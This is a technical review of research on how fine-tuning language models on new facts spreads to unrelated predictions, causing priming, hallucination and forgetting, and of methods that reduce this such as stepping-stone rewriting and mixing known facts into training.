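Perhaps most of the 0.45 comes from a component shared by nearly all of the model's representations. Updates that act through this common part would push every known fact toward Greece, then toward Japan, then toward Peru, and largely cancel because the new facts use all countries about equally. Only the overlap specific to cities would do lasting damage, and for identifiers that could be close to zero. The law's derivation leaves out this cancellation because it assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiments reused a limited list of countries. This conjecture can be tested, since it implies that the common part should matter a great deal when the new answers are all of one kind.

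The law says little about a single fact, for which the systematic pull toward the new answer matters more than the fluctuation.

### Attention to the name

Kaplan and colleagues varied only the name in a question, whereas Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the question itself in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first continued pretraining the model on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, then used 1,000 of them for training questions and kept the other 1,000 for tests. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

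A baseline model was trained only on questions about known people. In each of four other versions, the questions about one attribute concerned unknown people instead. When that attribute was the major, accuracy on the majors of known people fell from 51.9 to 24.4 percent. Accuracy on their birth years fell by only one point, and accuracy on their universities did not fall. Accuracy on a set of real-world questions fell from 19.9 to 16.5 percent, somewhat more than for birth years or universities.

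The loss of accuracy therefore depended strongly on the type of question. However, the other three attributes were partly protected, because training still included them for people the model had already learned about. In a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 74 percent of its original value on the affected attribute and by less than 3 percent on the others.

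Small amounts of new material could also reduce accuracy sharply. When Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of the known people for one attribute with unknown people, accuracy fell only slightly. When they also removed the remaining known people for that attribute, so that every example of it was new, the same number of unknown people caused a large drop. The vermilion text may resemble the second case, because few of the ordinary examples trained alongside it would have called for a color. This comparison is speculative, since even the small sets contained many people.

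To find out what had changed inside the model, Dang and colleagues looked at attention, which uses weights that add up to one to set how much each earlier token contributes to the representation at the current position. They measured the weight on the person's name at the point where the model produces the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of unknown people rose, both this weight and accuracy fell.

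If the name has less effect on the model's answer, the answer must depend more on the other words in the question. In "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", those words would be the same whoever the question was about, so the model can produce a plausible major that belongs to somebody else.

A correlation between attention and accuracy could arise in other ways, so the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. With the penalty, accuracy on the affected attribute and on the real-world questions fell much less. This is good evidence that changes in the attention layers contribute to the errors, but weaker evidence that the name is the crucial part. On the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though the model made fewer errors. The penalty also restricted everything the attention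 layers pass on, not just which tokens they draw on.

### Shared wording or shared meaning

Dang and colleagues next asked whether errors spread to questions that mean the same as the training questions or to questions that only look the same. They used twelve tasks that require a step of reasoning, such as working out which field a person's major belongs to. For each task they prepared variants, trained the model on the original task with unknown people, and compared its performance with that of a model trained on known people.

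The original question in this task is "What field does Darreus Hsiao's major belong to?" A variant with similar wording and the same meaning starts with "Which field" instead. One with different wording is "To which academic discipline can the major pursued by Hakam Cheng be categorized?" Another keeps most of the original words, but its answer is the first letter of the field.

| Test question compared with the original | Shared tokens | Drop in performance (percent) |
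|---|---|---|
| Same question | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.80 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.61 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.65 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.90 |

Changing the wording reduced the drop by 12.15 points when the meaning stayed the same and by 10.71 when it did not. Changing the meaning reduced it by only 2.19 points when the wording stayed similar and by 0.75 when it did not. These smaller reductions may also come partly from wording, since the questions with a different meaning shared fewer tokens with the original.

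"Different meaning" covers a narrow range here, because all the variants depend on the same attribute as the original task. To give the first letter of the field, for example, the model still has to recall the person's major. The experiment therefore varies how the model is asked for a fact and how it has to use it, but does not compare related facts with unrelated ones.

Wording and key overlap are related explanations, because a model computes its representations from the words, and similar wording usually produces similar representations. Kaplan and colleagues also changed the overlap by changing the tokens. Bergadena's representation is close to those of real cities because its name is made of pieces of theirs. Neither experiment varied one kind of similarity while holding the other constant.

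The loss of attention to names could even increase key overlap. If the name contributes less to the representation just before the answer, the representations for different people should become more alike, and an update for one person would then affect the others more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of new and known places moved apart during training, which seems to conflict with this. However, they measured those representations at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, and the representations just before the answer may have behaved differently.

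The two explanations would conflict over a paraphrase that shares few words with the original only if the representation before the answer mainly reflects meaning rather than wording. In that case, key overlap with the paraphrase should be high, and the drop of 6.65 looks too small. Measuring the overlap for the variants would be the obvious way to decide, but Dang and colleagues did not do this.

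An easy first check for priming would be to count the tokens that each Outlandish text shares with its test prompts and see whether that count predicts priming among texts with equally surprising keywords.

### A shift shared by all the old facts

In the experiments so far, the new answers were mostly varied. Palit and colleagues studied what happens when they all come from one part of the vocabulary. They first built a model small enough to analyze with equations, in which each fact links a key to an answer. The keys have a shared part:

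key of a fact = √α × (vector shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (vector specific to this fact)

The specific vectors point in random directions and are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. With α = 0.5, half of each key's squared length comes from the shared vector. In a language model, the shared part could reflect a common question format, such as "The hometown of … is".

The answers come from a vocabulary of 32 tokens, split into two halves. Old facts in group A have answers in the first half, and old facts in group B have answers in the second. After the model has learned both groups, training continues only on new facts, whose answers all lie in the second half.

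The network has two layers. The first turns a key into a hidden state, which a normalization step rescales to a fixed length. The second layer turns the rescaled state into logits. Language models contain similar normalization steps.

Once training on the new facts begins, the group A facts go through three phases: collapse, recovery and erosion.

**Collapse.** At first the model spreads its predictions for the new keys over both halves of the vocabulary, although every correct answer is in the second. The new facts' errors therefore have something in common, and each step of training pushes toward the second half. The old keys contain the same shared part as the new ones, so their hidden states move too:

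change in an old hidden state ≈ −η × α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift in the same way, toward the second half of the vocabulary. Accuracy on group A falls to 17 percent, mostly because answers from the other half now rank above the correct ones. The order within each correct answer's own half stays mostly intact, and the correct answer still ranks first there for 93 percent of the group A facts.

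**Recovery.** Because normalization fixes the length of the hidden state, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. This is useful at first, since the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. After the model has learned those facts, the individual parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in their way. Training then reduces it. Palit and colleagues derive an equation in which the shift grows or shrinks in proportion to

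σ × (shared margin) − *s* × (individual margin)

where *s* is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the individual part. The shared margin measures how much the shift's direction favors the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin measures the same for the parts specific to each fact. Early in training the shared margin is positive and the individual margin negative, so the shift grows. Later the shared margin is close to zero and the individual margin is positive, so the shift shrinks. The old answers then partly return.

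**Erosion.** The specific parts of the keys also overlap slightly, so each new fact causes a small, different shift in the prediction for each old one. Nothing reverses these shifts, and they build up into a slow, lasting loss of the old facts.

Each ingredient was necessary. Without normalization, the collapse was permanent. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the old hidden states still moved almost as far, but their push toward one half of the vocabulary was about ten times weaker, and the old facts faded only gradually. This supports the idea that evenly spread countries could cancel the effect of the shared part in the experiment with identifiers.

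### The same pattern in language models

Palit and colleagues then trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people. Half had answers from one part of the vocabulary and half from the other. After the model trained on 500 new people with answers from the second part, its accuracy on the first group fell to 12 percent before partly recovering. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits for each attribute removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion, which is strong evidence that the common shift caused the collapse.

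They also reset one group of weights at a time to its earlier values to find which were responsible for the shift. Resetting the attention weights that determine what information moves between positions removed 84 percent of the shift. Resetting those that help determine which tokens the information comes from removed 11 percent. In a version of the model that also had feed-forward layers, as ordinary language models do, those layers and the first kind of attention weights each accounted for about half of the shift.

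This is in slight tension with Dang and colleagues' finding that errors accompany a change in where attention goes, but both results can be right. Attention depends on the representations it receives as well as on its own weights, so a change in content at an earlier layer can redirect attention at a later one. The studies also explain different things, since the common shift accounts for the temporary collapse but not for all the errors that follow new facts.

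The last test used OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from ordinary text. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts, 87 percent of which the model answered correctly under their test conditions. They fine-tuned the model on two kinds of new facts in separate runs. One kind randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages to invented people. The other linked real products to manufacturers that the model did not know. No new answer began with the same token as a tracked answer.

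Accuracy on the old facts at first rose to about 93 percent. For every fact that became correct, the model had already assigned the right answer a higher probability than the other possible answers, but had assigned a still higher one to some continuation that was not among them. Training on short factual statements made answers in general more probable. This spillover was helpful, and it too reached facts unrelated to the new ones.

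Then accuracy fell, and the two runs diverged.

| Old facts answered correctly | After 80 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New facts about invented people | 28% | 38% |
| New facts about real products | 73% | 55% |

The model began to recover the old facts when the new facts were arbitrary, but kept losing them when the new facts were predictable. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to what the new facts have in common. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so a shared direction can only lead the model to the right region of the vocabulary. A product's name often indicates what kind of product it is, and therefore what kind of company makes it. The shared direction keeps helping the model choose between manufacturers, so training never reverses the shift.

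Removing the strongest direction of each weight update brought back many of the old facts in both runs, which suggests that much of the loss came from a shift in the model rather than erasure of the facts. After 400 steps, the model trained on facts about invented people was recovering but still answered fewer old questions than the model trained on facts about products. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, such as their number and the type of question, and the comparison comes from a single pretrained model.

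### One fact repeated

None of these experiments repeats a single fact the way the vermilion runs did, so what they suggest about it is inference.

When a model learns many new facts, the updates produce a common shift only to the extent that they point in the same direction. With one fact they align almost completely, because every exposure pushes toward the only new answer, "vermilion", from the same context. If the representations of contexts that call for a color share a component, each exposure should raise the logit of "vermilion" in all of them. That would fit the finding that priming is strong within a theme and weak outside it. It would also mean that the logit rises by similar amounts after the prompts about sand, skin and water.

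The shift would probably not reverse by itself. It reverses for arbitrary facts because it gets in the way of telling the new answers apart, and a single fact leaves nothing to tell apart. The case is closer to the products, taken to an extreme, since the shared direction leads all the way to the correct answer. In the equation for the shift, growth stops when

*s* = σ × (shared margin) / (individual margin)

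For many arbitrary facts, the shared margin soon falls almost to zero, and so does this resting size. For one fact, it could stay well above zero until the model has learned the text, after which the errors vanish and no longer change the shift. But the equation describes averages over many facts, so it may not hold for a single one. The ordinary examples in the same batches could also reduce the shift whenever they call for some other color.

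The amount of factual forgetting is harder to predict. Palit and colleagues found that accuracy on the old facts fell less when there were fewer new people. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, it stayed above 90 percent with 125 or 250 new people but fell as low as 53 percent with 500. When there are few new facts, each makes up a larger share of every update, and the model can learn them before the common shift grows very large. By that reasoning, one fact might make its keyword far more probable in many places and still displace few old answers.

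## When spread is correct inference and when it is error

After a model learns that Raul lives in Paris, it should become more likely to say that he speaks French, but no more likely to say that other people live in Paris. To tell correct inference from error, researchers have to decide which predictions the new fact should change.

### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls the further changes that a new fact requires "ripple effects". For example, if Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Some facts require many more changes than others. Moving Rome to France would change which country the Colosseum is in and what language the city speaks, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change little outside his family.

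Their benchmark tests one edit at a time. After an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling and include the new sibling's job when asked what Prince's siblings do for a living. It should include the new sibling when asked about the siblings of Prince by his full name or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should still be able to name his other siblings and his mother.

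Models edited with three different methods answered only 38 to 66 percent of such questions correctly on average, even though the test included only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model knew. Logical consequences were often especially hard, and *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls them the most challenging category. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked better than changing the weights, by 29 percentage points for the LLaMA model.

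An edit can spread too little and too much at once, so no single measure of how far it spreads can show whether it worked. After edits with the method ROME, GPT-2 gave 26.5 percent of the answers that followed logically from the edit and kept only 37.6 percent of the answers about the same subject that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits. Only about a fifth were the model's old answers, and the rest were evasions such as "unknown" or new errors.

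### Inference from repeated pairings

Out-of-context reasoning is using a learned fact to answer a different question when the fact is not in the prompt. Huang and colleagues argue that this ability produces both correct inferences and some hallucinations. Their experiment used fictitious people in five groups of 20, and the members of each group shared a fact and an implication. The training data stated the implication for only four people in each group and left the model to infer it for the other 16.

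They scored each model by the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates (the five facts and the five implications). A rank of 0 means the right answer came first. A model guessing among all ten would average 4.5, and one that knew the answer was a language but guessed among the five languages would average 2.

| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country of birth and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
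|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models inferred the real languages almost perfectly. They also learned most of the invented pairings, such as being born in Brazil and programming in Assembly, from four examples each. Of the 20 results for invented pairings, 17 are better than 2, and the exceptions are two for Qwen and one for Mistral. Existing knowledge may have interfered when people were assigned the wrong languages. For example, a model that ranks French first for a Parisian and the assigned language second scores 1, although it has learned something about the pairing.

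These figures probably show the models at their most susceptible, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test rank. They also repeated the experiment with real people, randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports. The average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, while random guessing among the sports would give 4.5.

### Why the model makes the leap

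To explain these results, Huang and colleagues analyzed a model with a single attention layer. It receives a person and a relation, such as Raul and "speaks", and assigns a logit to every possible answer. If the model gives fixed, equal attention to both,

logit of answer = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

*W* is a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each person or relation. In a transformer, *W* is the product of a value matrix, which extracts information from a token, and an output matrix, which turns that information into part of the prediction. Theorists often merge the two for convenience, since a single matrix can represent the same predictions. In an experiment on facts about 80 people, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the implications missing from that data.

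Many matrices fit the training data, and gradient descent tends toward different ones in the two versions. It tends toward the smallest sum of squared entries when it trains a merged matrix, and toward a product with a small nuclear norm when it trains separate matrices. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. Favoring a small nuclear norm therefore roughly means favoring solutions that explain the data with a few shared patterns.

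A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose the training data show that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. Fitting these facts sets three entries of a small matrix to 1 and leaves *x* free:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *x* |

The sum of squares is 3 + *x*², which is smallest when *x* is 0, so minimizing it leaves the merged model with no link between Raul and French. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when *x* is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when *x* is 1. At that point the two columns are identical, and one pattern, "Paris together with French", describes both people. Replacing French with Assembly would give the same result, because the matrix does not record whether a pairing makes sense.

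Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right implication leads every other answer by at least

min(1, √(people with fact and implication / people with only the fact))

on a scale where the training answers lead by at least 1. With four people who have both and 16 who have only the fact, the minimum lead is 0.5. A few examples are therefore enough. The proof covers one layer with fixed attention, so it makes the same explanation plausible for large models without establishing it.

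### Does this explain priming by one fact?

The preference for shared patterns does not seem to explain why vermilion spread to sand, because a single text has no repeated pairings. If nobody in the training data has both a fact and its implication, the guaranteed lead is zero. Minimizing the nuclear norm of a matrix with only one row would not produce the spread either. If the row for vermilion has a 1 for joy and *x* for sand, its nuclear norm is √(1 + *x*²), which is smallest when *x* is 0.

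The one-layer formula does suggest another way priming could arise, although Huang and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose a model with a merged matrix learns that the color of joy is vermilion. A gradient step raises W(vermilion, joy) and W(vermilion, color) by the same amount. A question about the color of sand also uses W(vermilion, color), so vermilion's logit rises half as much there. This is the simplest form of key overlap, and it occurs even in the merged model, which cannot infer Raul's language. Priming and out-of-context reasoning may well have different causes, then.

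A model can still correctly infer a new fact's consequences without repeatedly seeing the two paired, if it already has the other knowledge it needs. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned models on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" but not on their implications. The models could then say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. They argue that fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo, and that other parts of the network, which learned their roles in pretraining, retrieve that link and map Tokyo to Japanese.

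This account predicts that a model can learn to draw such inferences only if it sees facts before their implications. Feng and colleagues confirmed this in continued pretraining, where models failed to generalize if all the facts came after their implications. They taught many facts together, but each inference requires only one new fact and what the model already knew. The same mechanism may also have contributed to the near-perfect results for cities and languages in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so the invented pairings are cleaner evidence for Huang and colleagues' theory.

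How the model represents its existing knowledge also matters. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave arbitrary labels to the answers of known relations. For example, they labeled European places "crab" and Asian places "zebra", and trained models on some of the places without stating the rule. A model that learns "crab" for Paris and other European places should also give "crab" for Munich.

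Across 70 relations and eleven models, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how accurately a linear classifier could predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's representations before fine-tuning. The model's own accuracy on the original relation correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. So a measurement before training can predict useful spread, much as keyword probability predicts priming. But each relation had at least 25 training examples, so the result does not cover training on a single fact.

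"Crab" is the right answer for Munich only because the researchers assigned labels by continent. If they had given every city its own random animal, "crab" would have been an error. A model that has learned only the label for Paris cannot determine which rule applies.

### Facts that fail to appear

A model can also learn a fact and then fail to produce it when asked. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on invented biographies until it predicted the first token of the facts with over 99 percent accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people. It answered almost no questions correctly about the other half. Presenting the facts in varied ways during pretraining improved the results.

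*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated the two skills with a two-stage experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open model. One copy of the model first learned invented capitals only as statements, while another learned the same facts in five formats, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

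Both copies then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99 percent of the time. After "- Capital of X:", a format that neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements was never right, while the other was right 97.7 percent of the time. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the statement-only copy. It did handle some other new wordings, and its success depended most on the last few words before the answer. For example, it completed "The capital city of X is" correctly 88.5 percent of the time.

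Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal representation just before the answer. When they replaced the list format's representation with one from the statement format, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The fact was already in the weights, but the model did not retrieve it in the list format.

The representation during learning also mattered. In another run, they trained on the same statements but shifted this representation toward the one a different format would produce, then tested the model without any shift. Accuracy after "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after ordinary training and 10.0 percent after a random shift. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 48.2 percent to 72.2 percent with a random shift and to 99.3 percent with the targeted one. Some of the benefit in that model may come from variation during training, whatever its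 direction.

The studies measure different things, which partly explains why vermilion turns up in a sentence about sand while a well-learned capital does not appear after a colon. Jang and colleagues count an answer only if the model writes it, whereas the priming score also counts increases in probability too small to change the output.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. To name the right capital, the model has to pick it from the many others it learned in the same format. But the model can become more likely to call sand, skin and water vermilion without distinguishing between them. One text could therefore make a model more likely to call sand vermilion and still leave it unable to complete "Color of joy:".

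### What would it cost to stop all spread?

If learning a fact changed a model's predictions only on the injected text, the model could not infer that Raul speaks French, or even name his city when the question was worded differently. Mehri and Schütze argue that it may be a mistake to expect models to produce only claims that appear in their training data or strictly follow from them, because many useful inferences are only probably true.

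Even a partial reduction can remove the wrong things. Suppose a method halves every change in logits outside the text. If training would have made vermilion 316 times likelier after the prompt about sand, it now makes it about 18 times likelier. Now suppose the model prefers English to French as Raul's language by 4 logits, and that learning where he lives would have raised French by 5. With the method, French rises by only 2.5 and English stays ahead. The model loses the correct inference but keeps some of the priming. (These numbers are invented.)

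Restricting an update to part of the network can block particular kinds of inference from the new fact. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned only early layers, models could reason from John Doe to Tokyo and then to Japanese. But when the new fact was that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, they could not name the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple. Fine-tuning only late layers had the opposite effect. The first inference requires the new fact at the start of the reasoning, while the second requires it at the end, after the model has worked out which city the temple is in.

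Tests that measure only side effects do not reveal these problems. *MedKIT* (2026), a benchmark of medical knowledge, reports that editing the weights directly caused large changes in neighboring facts, while adding separate components for the edits caused almost none. Continued training caused mild damage. A method could do well on this measure because it is precise or because its edits have few effects of any kind.

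A good method would have to make the wanted changes without the unwanted ones, which may be possible because the two often affect answers to different questions. If Raul lives in Paris, most of what follows is about Raul, such as his country and language. Priming would make the model more likely to answer "Paris" when asked where unrelated people live. "Paris" should sometimes become more likely even when the question doesn't name Raul. For example, if Ana is married to Raul, the model should be more likely to answer "Paris" when asked where her husband lives, but that question still refers to Raul indirectly.

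Researchers could therefore test each injected fact with two sets of prompts, one about its subject and one about other subjects. For the story about the artist from Tajikistan, the first set could ask which languages the artist probably speaks, and the second could ask where other artists come from. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that priming is sometimes desirable, but when they test ways to reduce it, they measure memorization, priming and general text prediction, not how many correct inferences the model still makes.

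## Rewriting and mixing the training text to reduce spillover

If surprising keywords cause more priming, a text that leads up to its keyword gradually should cause less. Sun and colleagues tested this with a method they call "stepping-stone" augmentation. It changes only the training text, so a developer can use it with any model.

### Leading up to the keyword

In stepping-stone rewriting, the developer first checks the keyword's probability. If it is very low, a language model rewrites the text, and the developer trains on the new version. Sun and colleagues asked Gemini to keep the same content and facts but be less terse, to use a closely related word before the keyword, and to use the keyword only once, at the end.

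In one Outlandish text, a friend's strange book claims that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". In the rewritten version, the banana is no longer yellow but "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion".

In the original, "yellow" is the likely ending right up to the last word, so most of the claim's surprise falls on "vermilion". In the rewritten version, the phrase "instead of its typical yellow hue" rules out yellow early on, and "red-orange" narrows the choice further. By the end, "vermilion" is a natural name for the color the text has just described. With invented probabilities, the surprise might be divided like this:

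| Word | Probability in the original | Surprise | Probability in the rewrite | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instead | not in the text | – | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| red-orange | not in the text | – | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| vermilion | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Here the surprise adds up to 11.5 in both versions, but nothing guarantees this in practice, because the two texts contain different words.

The blog post *What happens when LLMs learn new things* compares the rewriting method to how the brain revisits a new event several times before fully integrating it. The comparison is loose, since the rewriting spreads the surprise over several words rather than over time.

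### How much priming fell

Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 texts, the four that had caused the most priming for each of the twelve keywords. The rewriting made the keywords much more probable before training, and the priming scores after training fell by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and about 50 percent in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b. The published abstract's range of 50 to 95 percent also covers a second method, which prunes the weight update. The abstract of the workshop version, *How new data pollutes LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, gives 50 to 75 percent for rewriting alone.

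The paper is inconsistent about how many keywords the rewriting experiments used. The main text describes 48 texts from twelve keywords, but according to the appendix, the experiments on all three models used only the first four keywords. With four texts per keyword, that would be 16 texts, which would still cover one keyword from each theme.

A 75 percent reduction divides the priming score by four. A score of 4 would fall to 1, which means no priming, but a score of 400 would fall to 100. The researchers chose the strongest primers, so many of the rewritten texts probably still caused much priming.

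Sun and colleagues call the rise in keyword probability drastic but show its size only in a chart, so it is hard to tell whether priming fell as much as the rise should have made it fall. In the earlier worked example with an overlap of 0.5, a sixteenfold rise would cut priming by 75 percent and a thousandfold rise by 97 percent.

They also measured the memorization score for the original text and report that the model had still learned it. This is encouraging because the rewritten version phrases the claim quite differently.

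### Two rival ways to rewrite

To test whether any rewriting would reduce priming, Sun and colleagues compared stepping stones with two alternatives on PaLM-2 XS. For plain rewrites, the researchers shuffled the sentences after Gemini restated the text in the same style. Earlier work, including *Physics of Language Models*, had found that presenting a fact in varied ways helps a model learn it. The plain rewrite of the banana text includes the phrase "dominant hue is vermilion".

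For the other alternative, Gemini described what would follow if the text were true, on the theory that priming might occur because the model fails to learn what the new fact logically implies. In the banana example, ripe bananas are vermilion, so textbooks need hasty revisions and artists question their perception of reality.

Both alternatives reduced priming less than stepping stones did. The paper shows the exact amounts only in a chart.

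Developers already rewrite training text on a large scale, but usually to improve recall. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes rewriting factual documents in several ways, including in the style of an old chronicle. In a short training run, rewriting a broad collection of factual web pages raised the score on a test of factual questions by about 3 percentage points.

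### Was lower surprise the cause?

The rewriting experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the original correlation, but rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability.

Some of the drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the texts. They picked the strongest primers among the 110 texts for each keyword, and some of those may have scored high because of a chance turn of phrase or the ordinary examples in the same batches. Scores picked for being high tend to be lower on a second measurement, even if the treatment does nothing. Plain rewrites partly control for this, since their scores should fall for the same reason, so the gap between the two methods is a better estimate of what stepping stones contribute than the full 75 percent. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison for Gemma or Llama.

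The stepping-stone version of the banana text is also longer than the plain rewrite, with 32 words instead of 16. The keyword makes up a smaller share of the training loss in a longer text, which might reduce priming. However, the version about consequences has 50 words, and that method reduced priming less than stepping stones did, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The words just before the keyword are a more serious problem. In the original, the keyword follows "the primary color of a ripe banana is", which closely resembles the test prompt "The color of the sand typically is". In the stepping-stone version, it follows "more accurately described as". If spillover depends on key overlap, training on the second phrase should affect the sand prompt less, however surprising the keyword is. Dang and colleagues likewise found that errors spread mostly to questions with similar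 wording. The plain rewrite doesn't control for this, because "dominant hue is" still resembles the test prompt.

A cleaner test would leave the last sentence unchanged and put the stepping stone before it. For example, the text could first say that bananas turn bright red-orange as they ripen. This should make "vermilion" more probable without changing the words right before it. Researchers could also randomly choose texts with unsurprising keywords and rewrite them to make the keywords surprising. If surprise causes priming, the rewritten texts should prime more than the originals.

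### Priming of the intermediate words

The priming score counts only the keyword, so stepping stones could lower the score by moving the priming to other words. For example, "red-orange" has a probability of 0.01 in the table. If the overlap is 0.5, training would make "red-orange" about ten times more likely in other contexts, by the rule from the worked example.

Suppose that after the prompt about sand, "vermilion" starts at a probability of 0.00001 and "red-orange" at 0.0005. Training on the original text would raise "vermilion" to about 0.003. Training on the rewrite would raise it to only 0.00003, but would raise "red-orange" to about 0.005. The priming score would be 99 percent lower, yet the model would be more likely to describe sand as one of these two colors than after training on the original. These numbers are invented, but researchers could easily measure the probabilities of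 the intermediate words with the same test prompts.

From the rewritten text, the model may also learn something other than the claim about bananas. The last step defines "vermilion" as a bright red-orange, which is true and has nothing to do with bananas. The memorization score for the original text is a partial check, because "red-orange" does not appear there. But the score is a ratio, so if the probability of "vermilion" in the original text rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score would be 100, and the model would still almost always give yellow as the color of bananas. Asking the model for the color of a ripe banana and of a ripe lemon would test more directly whether it had learned the claim.

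Some keywords may have no useful stepping stone. A text can lead up to "Tajikistan" by mentioning Central Asia, but it is hard to see what would lead up to an arbitrary phone number.

### Known facts alongside the new ones

A developer can also leave the new text unchanged and alter the other training examples. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from models that learned many new facts, and it concerns the loss of previously correct answers rather than priming.

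In experiments by Dang and colleagues, training on a small number of unknown people reduced accuracy much more when the data included no known people for the same attribute. When they kept some known people, accuracy declined slowly until unknown people made up most of the data. They found similar trends with real facts from Wikidata. Some of the loss may occur because removing the known people also leaves fewer training questions about the attribute. Testing a model trained on no questions about that attribute would show how much of the loss this explains.

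In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) provide a rare test with a single new fact. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know, either alone or with one or ten known facts for each new one. They then sorted the facts behind 21,036 questions by whether the model always, sometimes or never answered correctly. The table gives their measure of how many facts moved to a worse category.

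| New facts | No known facts added | One per new fact | Ten per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.160 |

Adding ten known facts reduced the losses when there were ten new facts, but more than doubled them when there was only one. With one new fact, the measure of improved answers also rose, from 0.034 to 0.056, so the added facts seem to have changed more answers in both directions. The results are irregular, with ten new facts alone causing more losses than fifty did, so some of the differences may be chance.

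Pletenev and colleagues conclude that adding known facts is an effective strategy, but their single-fact result does not support this. One possible reason is that they picked the known facts at random, whereas Dang and colleagues kept facts of the same type as the new ones. For the vermilion text, known facts of the same type would be ordinary statements about the colors of things.

The added facts should probably also have varied answers. Pletenev and colleagues found that when the training data was biased toward certain entities, the model tended to fall back on a few overrepresented answers, which looks like priming on a larger scale.

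Adding known facts to the training data can also slow learning. After ten passes through the data, the model had learned 98 percent of 3,000 new facts when trained on them alone, but only 48 percent when each came with ten known facts. When each came with ten rewordings of its question instead, the model learned 99 percent.

### Known facts at the end of training

The order of the examples also matters. Dang and colleagues propose KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts at the end of training. They tested it in what they consider the worst case, where all the earlier training questions were about unknown people. The added questions made up 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training data.

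For comparison, they trained one model on the same mixture in shuffled order and another entirely on known people. With 20 percent known facts at the end, accuracy came close to that of the model trained only on known people when the questions were about the invented people, and was slightly higher on real-world questions. KnownPatch also did much better than the shuffled mixture, even with only 5 percent known facts. Both models learned from the same examples, so the difference must come from the order.

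The researchers tested whether KnownPatch merely refreshes the model's memory of a particular type of fact by leaving one attribute out of the added questions. Accuracy on that attribute still recovered substantially. They attribute the recovery to attention, because the models also put more weight on the person's name again. The recovery would also fit Palit and colleagues' finding that many lost answers can return with further training on other facts.

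The tests measure how well the model answers questions about facts it already knew. A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts would also need to know how many of them the model retains after the added training.

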